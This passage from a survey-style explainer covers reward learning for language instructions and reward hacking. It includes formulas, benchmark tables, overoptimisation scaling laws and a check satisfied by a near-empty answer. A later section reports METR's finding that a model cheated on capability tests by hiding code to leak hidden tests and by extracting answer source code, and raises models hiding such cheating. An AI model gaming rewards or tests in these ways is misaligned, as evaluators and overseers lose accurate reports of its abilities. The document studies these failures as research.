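$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)-\rho^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s),a,c)$$

Here $\rho^{\mathcal{D}}$ is how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\rho^{*}_{\theta}$ is how often the calculated policy does, and $o(s)$ is what the agent sees in that state. Calculating the policy exactly requires a complete map of the house, but the reward requires only the agent's view and the command, so it can score behaviour in an unmapped house.

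Fu and colleagues tested new combinations of objects and places in familiar houses, and then tasks in new houses. For the methods that learn a reward, they again used an exact solver to find the best policy under that reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
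| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with an exact solver | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Network trained on the true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The network in the last row was trained on the true rewards, so it serves only as an upper limit. A user who had those rewards would not need to learn them. Even this network lost 20 points in new houses, so part of LC-RL's loss probably comes from unfamiliar rooms being hard to interpret, whatever the training signal.

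GAIL and LC-RL did equally well on the training tasks, and LC-RL's lead appeared mainly in new houses, as Fu and colleagues had expected.

The gap between LC-RL and copying, 36.4% against 8.5%, is weaker evidence for learning rewards than it looks, because LC-RL's policy came from a solver with a full map of the new house, while the copying agent had to find its way from what it could see.

AGILE's 15.1% is also hard to compare with the other figures. During training, LC-RL and GAIL used the exact solver, but AGILE's policy learned with DQN, a standard trial-and-error method. The policy seldom found the goals, so the discriminator had few good attempts to learn from. Even in the training houses, AGILE never learned to move an object, and it solved 40.9% of the "go to" tasks. Comparing LC-RL with GAIL removes the difference in solvers, but GAIL lacks AGILE's goal-state examples and its filter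 for false negatives. Fu and colleagues did not combine AGILE's discriminator with an exact solver.

AGILE's success rate also fell the least in new houses. On "go to" tasks it fell from 40.9% to 30.6%, while GAIL's fell from 73.5% to 35.4% and LC-RL's from 69.7% to 39.4%. Perhaps a detector of goal states carries over well, or AGILE may have learned only the easiest tasks, which would be easy in any house.

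### Learning a new house without a map

The argument for learning rewards depends on an agent being able to use them to learn its own way around. Fu and colleagues tested this by training new policies on the learned rewards with DQN, which needs no map. They also tried adding *shaping*, extra rewards for steps that bring the agent closer to the goal. Computing these extra rewards requires the map, so this version only helps to diagnose the problem.

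| Reward | Solver | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| LC-RL | exact | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Trained on true rewards | DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Trained on true rewards | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| Trained on true rewards | exact | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

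Without hints, LC-RL's reward produced an 8.0% success rate in new houses, about the same as copying. The rate was low partly because an agent exploring at random almost never reaches the goal within the 30-step limit. This also limited the network trained on the true rewards, which led to a success rate of only 9.2%.

The other cause is noise in the learned reward. With the same hints, the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time using rewards from the network trained on true rewards, but only 14.9% of the time using LC-RL's. LC-RL's reward has many small, meaningless variations across a house. These don't have to mislead an exact solver, because the large reward at the goal outweighs them. But an agent that hasn't found the goal receives only the small variations, and it may settle wherever the reward is slightly positive.

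So on these tasks, LC-RL's advantage depended on a map that the agent would often not have. The immovable-squares test avoided the exploration problem because the board was small and the policy had already learned most of what it needed.

### Why a discriminator may not be a reusable reward

Justin Fu and Sergey Levine, who worked on LC-RL, had already studied when a learned reward still works in new surroundings. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that GAIL's ideal discriminator eventually outputs 0.5 everywhere, so a new policy can't learn from it. AGILE's filter and goal-state examples avoid this problem.

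A second problem affects rewards inferred from behaviour in general. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Replacing the true reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, never changes which policy is best. Along any route, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so a detour cannot earn more of them. Someone who sees only good behaviour therefore cannot tell $r$ from $\hat{r}$.

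The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose the left-hand door in a hall leads to the fruit bowl, and $\Phi$ is 1 in the hall and 3 in the room beyond. With a discount of 0.99, going through the door adds $0.99 \times 3 - 1 = 1.97$ to the reward. Coming back adds $0.99 \times 1 - 3 = -2.01$, so walking back and forth through the door brings no net gain.

Now suppose the reward network takes as input the current state and the action, but not the state the action leads to. It can fit the same reward by assigning 1.97 to "go left in the hall". In a house where the door on the left is locked, the network still assigns 1.97 to that action, even though the agent stays in the hall. The agent can collect more reward by pushing at the door for the whole episode than by looking for another route.

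### Conditions for a transferable reward

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), the method that Fu, Luo and Levine propose, builds the discriminator so that the shaping has somewhere else to go:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the learned reward, and $h$ accounts for the shaping. The discriminator is given the probability that the current policy $\pi$ chooses the action, so $f$ only has to learn the rest. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$, or $f$ plus a bonus for varied behaviour. After training, one discards $h$ and uses $g$ in the new world.

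Fu, Luo and Levine prove that a learned reward leads to the right policy under any dynamics (any rule for what actions do) if four conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state.
- The learned reward has the same best policy as the true one in the training world.
- The training world is *decomposable*: from the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state, one can recover the two parts. One way to ensure this is to let the agent stay put in every state, provided that it can also get from any state to any other.

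If actions also have fully predictable results, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. The researchers also prove that, conversely, a reward that works under every possible dynamics must depend only on the state. In small random worlds with 16 states, their method recovered the true reward. On larger simulated control tasks, it did about as well as GAIL when nothing changed and far better when the dynamics changed.

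AGILE's reward model depends only on states, which satisfies the second condition, so it can't learn to reward the act of pushing at a door. But the theorem doesn't cover AGILE, because its training never checks that the expert's behaviour would be optimal under the learned reward. The reward still carries over if the model classifies every state correctly, but depending only on states doesn't correct errors about states that the old policy never reached.

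The theorem also does not cover new images. LC-RL's network takes only the agent's view and the command as input, so it cannot reward particular actions either. Its success rate still fell by 30 points in new houses, where the rooms looked different and were connected differently.

A reward that depends only on the state cannot express many ordinary requests, such as carrying a cup gently. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, try to relax this restriction. Their discriminator receives both the state and the action, in a compressed form that contains as little information as possible about the dynamics. Their final reward also combines discriminators from different stages of training, so it depends less on the mistakes of any one policy. They tested it on four simulated movement tasks that had changed dynamics and did not involve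 language. It agreed with the true reward more closely than the rewards learned by earlier adversarial methods did.

### Directions in people's own words

GridLU's instructions come from a formal grammar and LC-RL's from templates. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used directions that people had written. The dataset they used, Room-to-Room, has 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings, which the agent sees as panoramic photographs. Online workers wrote three sets of directions for each route, averaging 29 words each. They chose very different landmarks, so the same stopping place is beside a purple wall in one description, near green sofas and window panes in another, and to the right of a TV in a third.

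Zhou and Small's method, LangGoalIRL, gives the instruction as an input to AIRL's discriminator and policy, and adds a mechanism that picks out the words relevant to the current view. It also has a *goal generator*, a network that generates directions for a given route. These directions serve as additional descriptions of the expert's routes, as descriptions of the routes the agent took, and as new tasks for training the policy.

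The table gives success rates in percent over eight runs. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the end of the route.

| Method | New directions, familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| LC-RL, trained by sampling with AIRL | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Behavioural cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| LangGoalIRL without generated directions | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| LangGoalIRL | 53.0 | 35.7 |
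| LangGoalIRL after practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1 |

Without the generated directions, learning a reward was hardly better than copying the expert's actions. The generated directions helped only when the discriminator learned from them too. When the policy practised on them but the discriminator did not train on them as correct descriptions, success in familiar buildings *fell* from 44.9% to 39.9%. When it did, success rose to 50.3%. So a reward trained on some 14,000 human instructions could not reliably judge new directions, even in buildings it knew. (Using the generated directions only as positive examples for the discriminator also did harm, because it opened up a shortcut.)

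The figures for new buildings mostly measure the policy, which received no further training there. For the last row, however, Zhou and Small first let a policy that ignores instructions travel 15,000 routes through the new buildings. The goal generator described each route, and LangGoalIRL used the routes and their descriptions as expert examples to retrain both the policy and the discriminator. Success rose from 35.7% to 49.1% without any human directions for those buildings. It was 34.7% when the routes were chosen randomly instead. Since the reward changed along with the policy, this result supports updating a reward in new surroundings rather than keeping it fixed.

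### Why goal states suit route directions badly

AGILE did much worse than behavioural cloning on these directions. Zhou and Small suggest that a main reason is AGILE's reward, which is either 0 or 1 and rarely 1. LangGoalIRL's discriminator scores each step instead.

Route directions make the shortage of rewards worse. Most of their words describe what to do on the way, such as turning slightly left and crossing a hallway. AGILE treats correct intermediate steps as negative examples, so an agent that follows most of the directions perfectly and then takes the wrong door gets no reward for the steps it got right.

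It can also be impossible to identify the end of a route without knowing the rest of it. A building may have a dozen doorways, and only someone who has followed the directions so far can tell which one "wait there" means. The published version of AGILE judges a single image, so it could not take the route into account. Zhou and Small's version could in principle do so, because they gave their agents a memory of earlier views.

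The three-metre test also counts an agent as successful if it reaches the right place by a route other than the one described, so a 53% success rate doesn't mean the agent followed 53% of the directions.

### A frozen reward for new robot tasks

AGILE's held-out test evaluated a trained agent, and the immovable-squares test used familiar instructions. *ReWiND* combined the difficulties of both tests by freezing a reward model and using it to teach tasks that neither the reward model nor the policy had trained on.

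Its reward model watches a video up to the current frame and estimates how much of the task is complete. For a demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is simply $t/T$. For a video of some other task, the target is zero throughout:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},c)^2$$

The partly reversed videos serve as the failed attempts. A reward for progress gives the agent something to learn from before it first succeeds, which LC-RL's agents lacked. ReWiND's policy also starts with some skill because it is first trained on the same demonstrations.

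In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the researchers trained ReWiND on 20 tasks with five demonstrations each. They then gave it eight new tasks without any new demonstrations. After 100,000 steps of practice, its average success rate over the middle half of the results was 79%, about twice that of the best competing reward model.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while the same competing method went from 8% to 10%. Three of the five tasks were new: they involved heavy clutter, a new spatial arrangement and an unfamiliar phrase, "put the fruit-colored object in the box".

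In ReWiND, the agent received a bonus whenever it completed the task, in addition to the learned reward. With the real robot, a person signalled when the task was complete. The bonus alone led to almost no success in simulation, so the learned reward contributed a great deal. But the researchers could not replace the person with a threshold on the learned reward, like the one AGILE relies on, because the reward's range varied from one new task to another.

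The surroundings were also less new than the tasks, because ReWiND needs demonstrations from the scene where the robot will work. The researchers tested how well its rewards ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, with 1 being a perfect score. It scored 0.82 with those demonstrations and 0.18 without them, even though the model still had a large collection of recordings from other robots.

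Changes in wording caused less trouble. For each of 17 new tasks, the researchers wrote three alternative instructions, such as "shut the door" for "close the door", and measured how closely the reward followed progress through a successful video. The average correlation was 0.74, but it dropped to 0.52 when they left out the paraphrases a language model had written for the training tasks. The commands were short, though, and far simpler than Room-to-Room's directions.

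### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Newer reward models are designed to work across many robots and scenes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and none did well across all tasks. The researchers' own two models, trained on about 45,000 scored recordings, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. The training data for these two models came from the same collections as the test recordings, which probably helped.

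A benchmark like this tests reward models on recordings, and a good score is useful only if the reward can also train a robot. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on its rewards. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the true reward, while a learned reward of 0 or 1 for each whole attempt did much worse. AGILE gives its rewards of 0 or 1 at every step and corrects its model during training, so that result may not apply to it directly. In trials with a real robot, rewards from Lee and colleagues' larger model led to better policies than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as good as those trained on rewards from people.

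*RoboReward* attributes the weakness of general models to a lack of precision. *Large Reward Models* (2026) shows the risk of relying on a general model. Two real robots learned four tasks by copying recorded actions, with or without progress scores to weight the recordings. The scores came either from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, or from a version specialised for rewards. Each entry is the number of successes in 60 attempts.

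| Task | No scores | Scores from Qwen3-VL | Scores from the specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Put a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Take a tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The general model made the robot much better at one task and much worse at another, and a user could not have predicted from the instructions which would happen. The specialised model helped on all four tasks.

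On entirely new material, a general model can still outperform specialised methods of extracting a reward. *D&A* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 54 new recordings, half of them failures, with ten machine-written paraphrases of each instruction. Asking a strong general model for a score worked far better than GVL and TOPReward, which derive rewards from such models less directly. *D&A*'s own method, which has the model describe the video before assessing it, did better still. The benchmark covers only 14 tasks, all on one type of robot arm, so it tests new scenes and wording more than new robots.

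Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) doubt that a separate reward model is worth having. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, they argue that errors in the reward model spread first to the agent's predictions of future reward and then to the agent's actions. They instead ask Gemini which of two recorded attempts better fits a description of the task, and train the policy directly on the answers. On four Meta-World tasks, their method averaged 70.0% success, compared with 61.7% for a method that first turns a vision-language model's preferences into a reward.

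This works without a reward model because Gemini already connects the words with the images. But the method produces nothing that can score a robot's attempts as it practises somewhere new. For the simulated tasks, Luu and colleagues used a dataset of 2,500 recorded episodes and 10,000 comparisons, which took about ten hours to collect. A policy for another task would need its own recordings and comparisons, whereas ReWiND's frozen reward needs only a new instruction, as long as the robot stays in the same scene.

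## How do agents exploit a reward learned for instructions?

A reward model that scores recordings accurately may still train a policy badly. Unlike a fixed recording, a policy changes its behaviour to get more reward, and one way to get more is to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in this way without following the instruction.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, take a formal definition from earlier work by Joar Skalse and others. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be a policy's average return under the true reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average return under the learned one. The learned reward is *hackable* if there are two policies for which

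$$J_{\hat r}(\pi_2) > J_{\hat r}(\pi_1) \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi_2) < J_r(\pi_1).$$

Going from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ raises the learned reward but makes the agent worse at the task. One such pair makes a reward hackable, even if training never comes near it. Hacking happens only if training moves the agent from a policy like $\pi_1$ to one like $\pi_2$.

### Failure, noise and hacking

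An agent can fail without exploiting the learned reward. For example, when AGILE's agent got stuck while building shapes among eight blocks, the learned and true rewards were probably both low.

A noisy reward can also leave both low. LC-RL's reward did this for agents that learned in new houses by trial and error, but an exact solver using the same reward succeeded far more often.

So a stronger optimiser helps when the reward is merely noisy. When the reward is hackable, a stronger optimiser can do more harm, since it is more likely to find the mistakes. The learned reward alone doesn't show which is happening, because it rises both when the agent learns the task and when it hacks the reward. Someone also has to measure success on the real task. (AGILE's early false positives probably weren't hacking in this sense, because the agent's real success kept rising.)

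### Arriving without putting the object down

Fu and colleagues examined the rewards that LC-RL learned for commands such as "move pan to living room". One common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination with the object, even if it didn't put the object down. The reward model had learned something like "be in the living room with the pan" instead of "leave the pan in the living room".

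The demonstrations make this an easy mistake. LC-RL raises the reward in states the demonstrator visits, and a demonstrator has to enter the living room with the pan before putting it down there. The two states are only one action apart, so the demonstrations contain little to distinguish them.

Fu and colleagues say that the error shows in the success rates, which they describe as much lower for "move" tasks than for "go to" tasks. Their figures, in percent, only partly agree:

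| Tasks | "Go to", LC-RL | "Go to", trained on true rewards | "Move", LC-RL | "Move", trained on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 69.7 | 85.0 | 63.8 | 87.0 |
| New tasks, familiar houses | 47.8 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 82.5 |
| New houses | 39.4 | 62.3 | 32.1 | 70.6 |

On new tasks in familiar houses, LC-RL did better at moving objects than at going to them. But the network trained on the true rewards, which is a better baseline, also did better on "move" tasks throughout. LC-RL fell short of that network by 15 to 23 points on "go to" tasks and by 23 to 39 points on "move" tasks. LC-RL therefore had extra difficulty with moving objects, though part of this may come from having to identify both an object and a destination.

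In this case the researchers saw the flaw in the reward itself. It's fairly safe to infer that the flaw caused failures, because the exact solver always finds the best policy under the learned reward. Whenever standing in the living room with the pan earned more than putting it down, the solver's agent would have stood there.

### Matching the instruction without finishing the task

*Expert Fake Conditioning* is the version of Fake Conditioning that swaps the instructions on the expert's demonstrations instead of the agent's episodes, so its discriminator never trains on the agent's behaviour. The table gives percentage success rates on PutNextLocal, a task where the agent has to put one object next to another.

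| Share of demonstrations | Expert Fake Conditioning | The same with Done Detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 91.0 | 96.9 |
| 1/8 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| All | 53.1 | 99.6 |

With all the demonstrations, even ordinary GAIL reached 94.9%.

The discriminator's positive and negative examples were all complete demonstrations. It could therefore learn to tell whether a demonstration matched its instruction by checking which objects the expert handled, without learning what a finished task looks like. An agent might then score well by carrying the green ball towards the red key and declaring the task done. The Done Detector learns from demonstrations cut short. Adding it raised success to 99.6%, so unfinished episodes were probably the main weakness.

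Żołna and colleagues had expected this kind of problem, because a discriminator trained only on the expert's behaviour may score the agent's behaviour wrongly. They infer from the success rates that the agent "seems" to have exploited the discriminator.

Success collapsed only with the full set, which is odd because more demonstrations should make a discriminator more accurate. One unlucky run can't explain the collapse, since even if one of the three runs had scored zero, the other two would have averaged only about 80%. But on the other two tasks success held steady or rose as the demonstrations increased, so the collapse appears in just one of nine combinations of task and dataset. Hacking is a plausible explanation, and a record of the rewards the failing agents were earning would confirm it or rule it out.

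### Directions that earned reward whatever the agent did

One test of LangGoalIRL used the directions written by its goal generator only as positive examples for the discriminator. The negative examples and the policy's practice tasks used only directions written by people. Success in familiar buildings fell from 44.9% to 42.7%.

The discriminator could now recognise many of the positive examples from the directions alone. Zhou and Small observed that it did, giving generated directions a high reward whatever action the agent took. It had partly learned to detect whether a machine had written the directions, rather than whether a step followed them.

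The flaw was obvious, but the agent could not exploit it because it practised only on people's directions, and the shortcut gave those no reward. Success probably dropped slightly because the discriminator had learned less about routes. If the policy had also practised on the generated directions, its attempts would have become negative examples with the same style of wording, and the shortcut would have stopped working. That combination did raise the success rate.

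### How the true score rises and then falls

To watch hacking develop, researchers have to track both the learned reward and the true one as they increase the optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against one of these *proxy* rewards and scored the results with the gold model.

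They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the result had moved from the original model by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it depends only on $n$:

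$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own constants, which vary with the proxy's size and amount of training data.

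Invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ show how the best-of-n formula behaves:

| Answers generated ($n$) | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here. Beyond that point, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, a decline called *overoptimisation*. By the gold score, the best of 22,000 answers is hardly better than the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

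Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline so easily. Suppose that the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both are normally distributed around zero. The average true score of answers with a given proxy score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X] = \hat X \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true score, answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average true score of 2. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Since the gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution from the one assumed here or the proxy is wrong in other ways.

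Larger proxies and more data both improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

In these experiments the proxy stayed fixed while the language model changed. AGILE keeps retraining its reward model, so the formulas don't directly predict how its agents would behave.

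### What later work changed

The curve had a similar shape in a setting without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4's judgements used as the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Models often use answer length as a shortcut, but correcting for it didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

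Researchers have more recently tried to predict when the decline will begin. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include the amount of preference data as a variable in the scaling law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

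The finding about policy size may not hold for newer reward models, some of which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that with these, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality but peaked at about step 130 of training. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the recorded period. Larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but the paper warns that the curves do not prove this. It also uses a learned model to measure quality.

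Reasoning also makes reward models more accurate on validation tests. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains on the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training.

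Liu and colleagues add that reward models that score each step of an argument can be severely hacked, because their scores are noisier than a single score for the whole answer. Scoring each step gives a policy more rewards to learn from, but the reward model also has many more chances to be wrong.

A policy can exploit a very simple mistake in a reward model. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contain an apology.

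### Checks that a nearly empty answer can pass

Programmed checks have the same problem if they cover only part of an instruction. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied IFBench, a benchmark that adds constraints to ordinary requests. For example, a request might ask for an explanation, with the constraint that the answer include exactly five numbers. The only check is a program that tests the constraint, so the explanation goes unchecked.

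When one such request had no constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer got an average quality score of 9.33 out of 10 from three other language models. With the constraint, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check because it contains five numbers, but scored 2.00 for quality. Across the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

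Bayes' rule shows what the check leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints, and the second is high when it is a likely answer to the request. The programmed check replaces only the first term.

Comparing models before and after training on that check gives clearer evidence of hacking than comparing different models, because the starting point is the same. Yoon and colleagues trained language models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of constraints satisfied on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Where it passed both times, quality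 still fell by 1.26 points, so training also damaged answers that didn't need to change.

Rewarding the missing second term as well did not fix the problem in the smallest model that Yoon and colleagues trained. They added a bonus for answers to which the original model assigned a high probability based on the request alone. The smallest model exploited this bonus by writing more repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly lower than after training on the check alone.

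These quality scores come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have its own blind spots. But the answers also became shorter and repetitive, which supports the scores, and a reader can see without a judge model that five numbers are not an explanation.

### When more reward means fewer correct answers

Training on an imperfect check doesn't always lead to hacking. Moya and colleagues work out when it does. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the check accepts, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then

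$$p_G = p\,(1-q).$$

If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 60%, correct answers fall from 42% to 32% of the total. Differentiating with respect to training time gives the general condition. Correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where a dot means a rate of change. The left side is the loss as accepted answers shift from correct to wrong, and the right side is the gain from having more accepted answers.

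Accepting wrong answers can also lead the policy to produce more of them. The check rewards every accepted answer equally, so the more of them are wrong, the more the policy's updates favour wrong answers. Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of wrong answers in a simple simulation. With 10% wrong, both reward and correctness improved. With 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and with 50% it declined throughout.

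A later experiment used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors before them, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

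This is a very clear demonstration of reward hacking, but the researchers encouraged it. They planted the hint, and they had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that pass the check. The result therefore shows how far hacking can go, but gives little evidence of how often it happens without such encouragement.

Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed check, no program can tell from the prompts, answers and rewards alone whether every accepted answer is correct, however much data it has. If the same check accepted only correct answers in one world and some wrong ones in another, the policy would produce the same answers, receive the same rewards and make the same updates in both. In practice, a rising reward doesn't prove that the agent is doing better, so someone has to look at the results. This also applies when using AGILE without a programmed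 reward.

### Cheating on a test of ability

Agents also exploit the scoring when researchers test them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

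The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 20 times higher. A third estimate leaves out the attempts that involved cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those attempts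 out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR's account is about test scores, so it does not show that the model learned to cheat from a faulty reward in training. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR might become more worried if later models appeared to cheat much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

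## Does adversarial training make a reward harder to exploit?

AGILE's reward model trains on the agent's own behaviour, so it should correct the mistakes the agent exploits. The agent has to keep visiting a failed state to collect an undeserved reward there, and each visit adds another negative example to the buffer.

The formula for the ideal score, $D^* = p/(p+q)$, supports this argument. The expert never supplies a failed state, so $p$, the state's frequency among the expert's examples, is zero. Its score is therefore zero as soon as $q$, its frequency among the negatives, is above zero. With an ideal discriminator, the agent could not keep exploiting any failed state, but real training departs from this ideal in several ways.

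### Exploits that drop out of the training data

AGILE's filter discards the agent's highest-scoring states because they are probably successes, but an exploited state also has a high score by definition. With $\rho$ at 25%, the filter discards the top 75% of states, so it can remove every instance of an exploited state even if the agent spends most of the episode there. The discriminator then gets no direct evidence of its mistake, though it may still learn from similar states with lower scores.

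This danger seems to have been small on the spatial relations task, since the strict filter gave the most stable agents. A looser filter let some successes into the negatives, which apparently did more harm than the strict filter did by keeping out any exploited states.

The buffer holds only recent pairs, so exploited states that pass the filter don't stay in it for long. Once the agent stops using an exploit, the examples of it disappear from the buffer. The discriminator may then stop classifying those states as wrong, and the agent can go back to them.

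Cai and colleagues trained language models against a critic that learns to pick out the expert's answer. The model cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic. To counter this, they stored every past answer and drew half of the critic's training pairs from that store. Their smallest model then solved 41.3% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 35.4% without the store. Without the store, adversarial training did no better than plain fine-tuning on the expert's answers, which reached 35.7%.

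### Failures that look like successes

A discriminator can reject a failure only if its input shows the failure. Suppose the instruction is "put fresh water in the vase" and the agent leaves the old water in. The image of the agent's result looks the same as the expert's, so $p$ is above zero for that image, and further training cannot teach the discriminator to tell the two cases apart. This problem does not arise in GridLU because its images show the complete state of the world.

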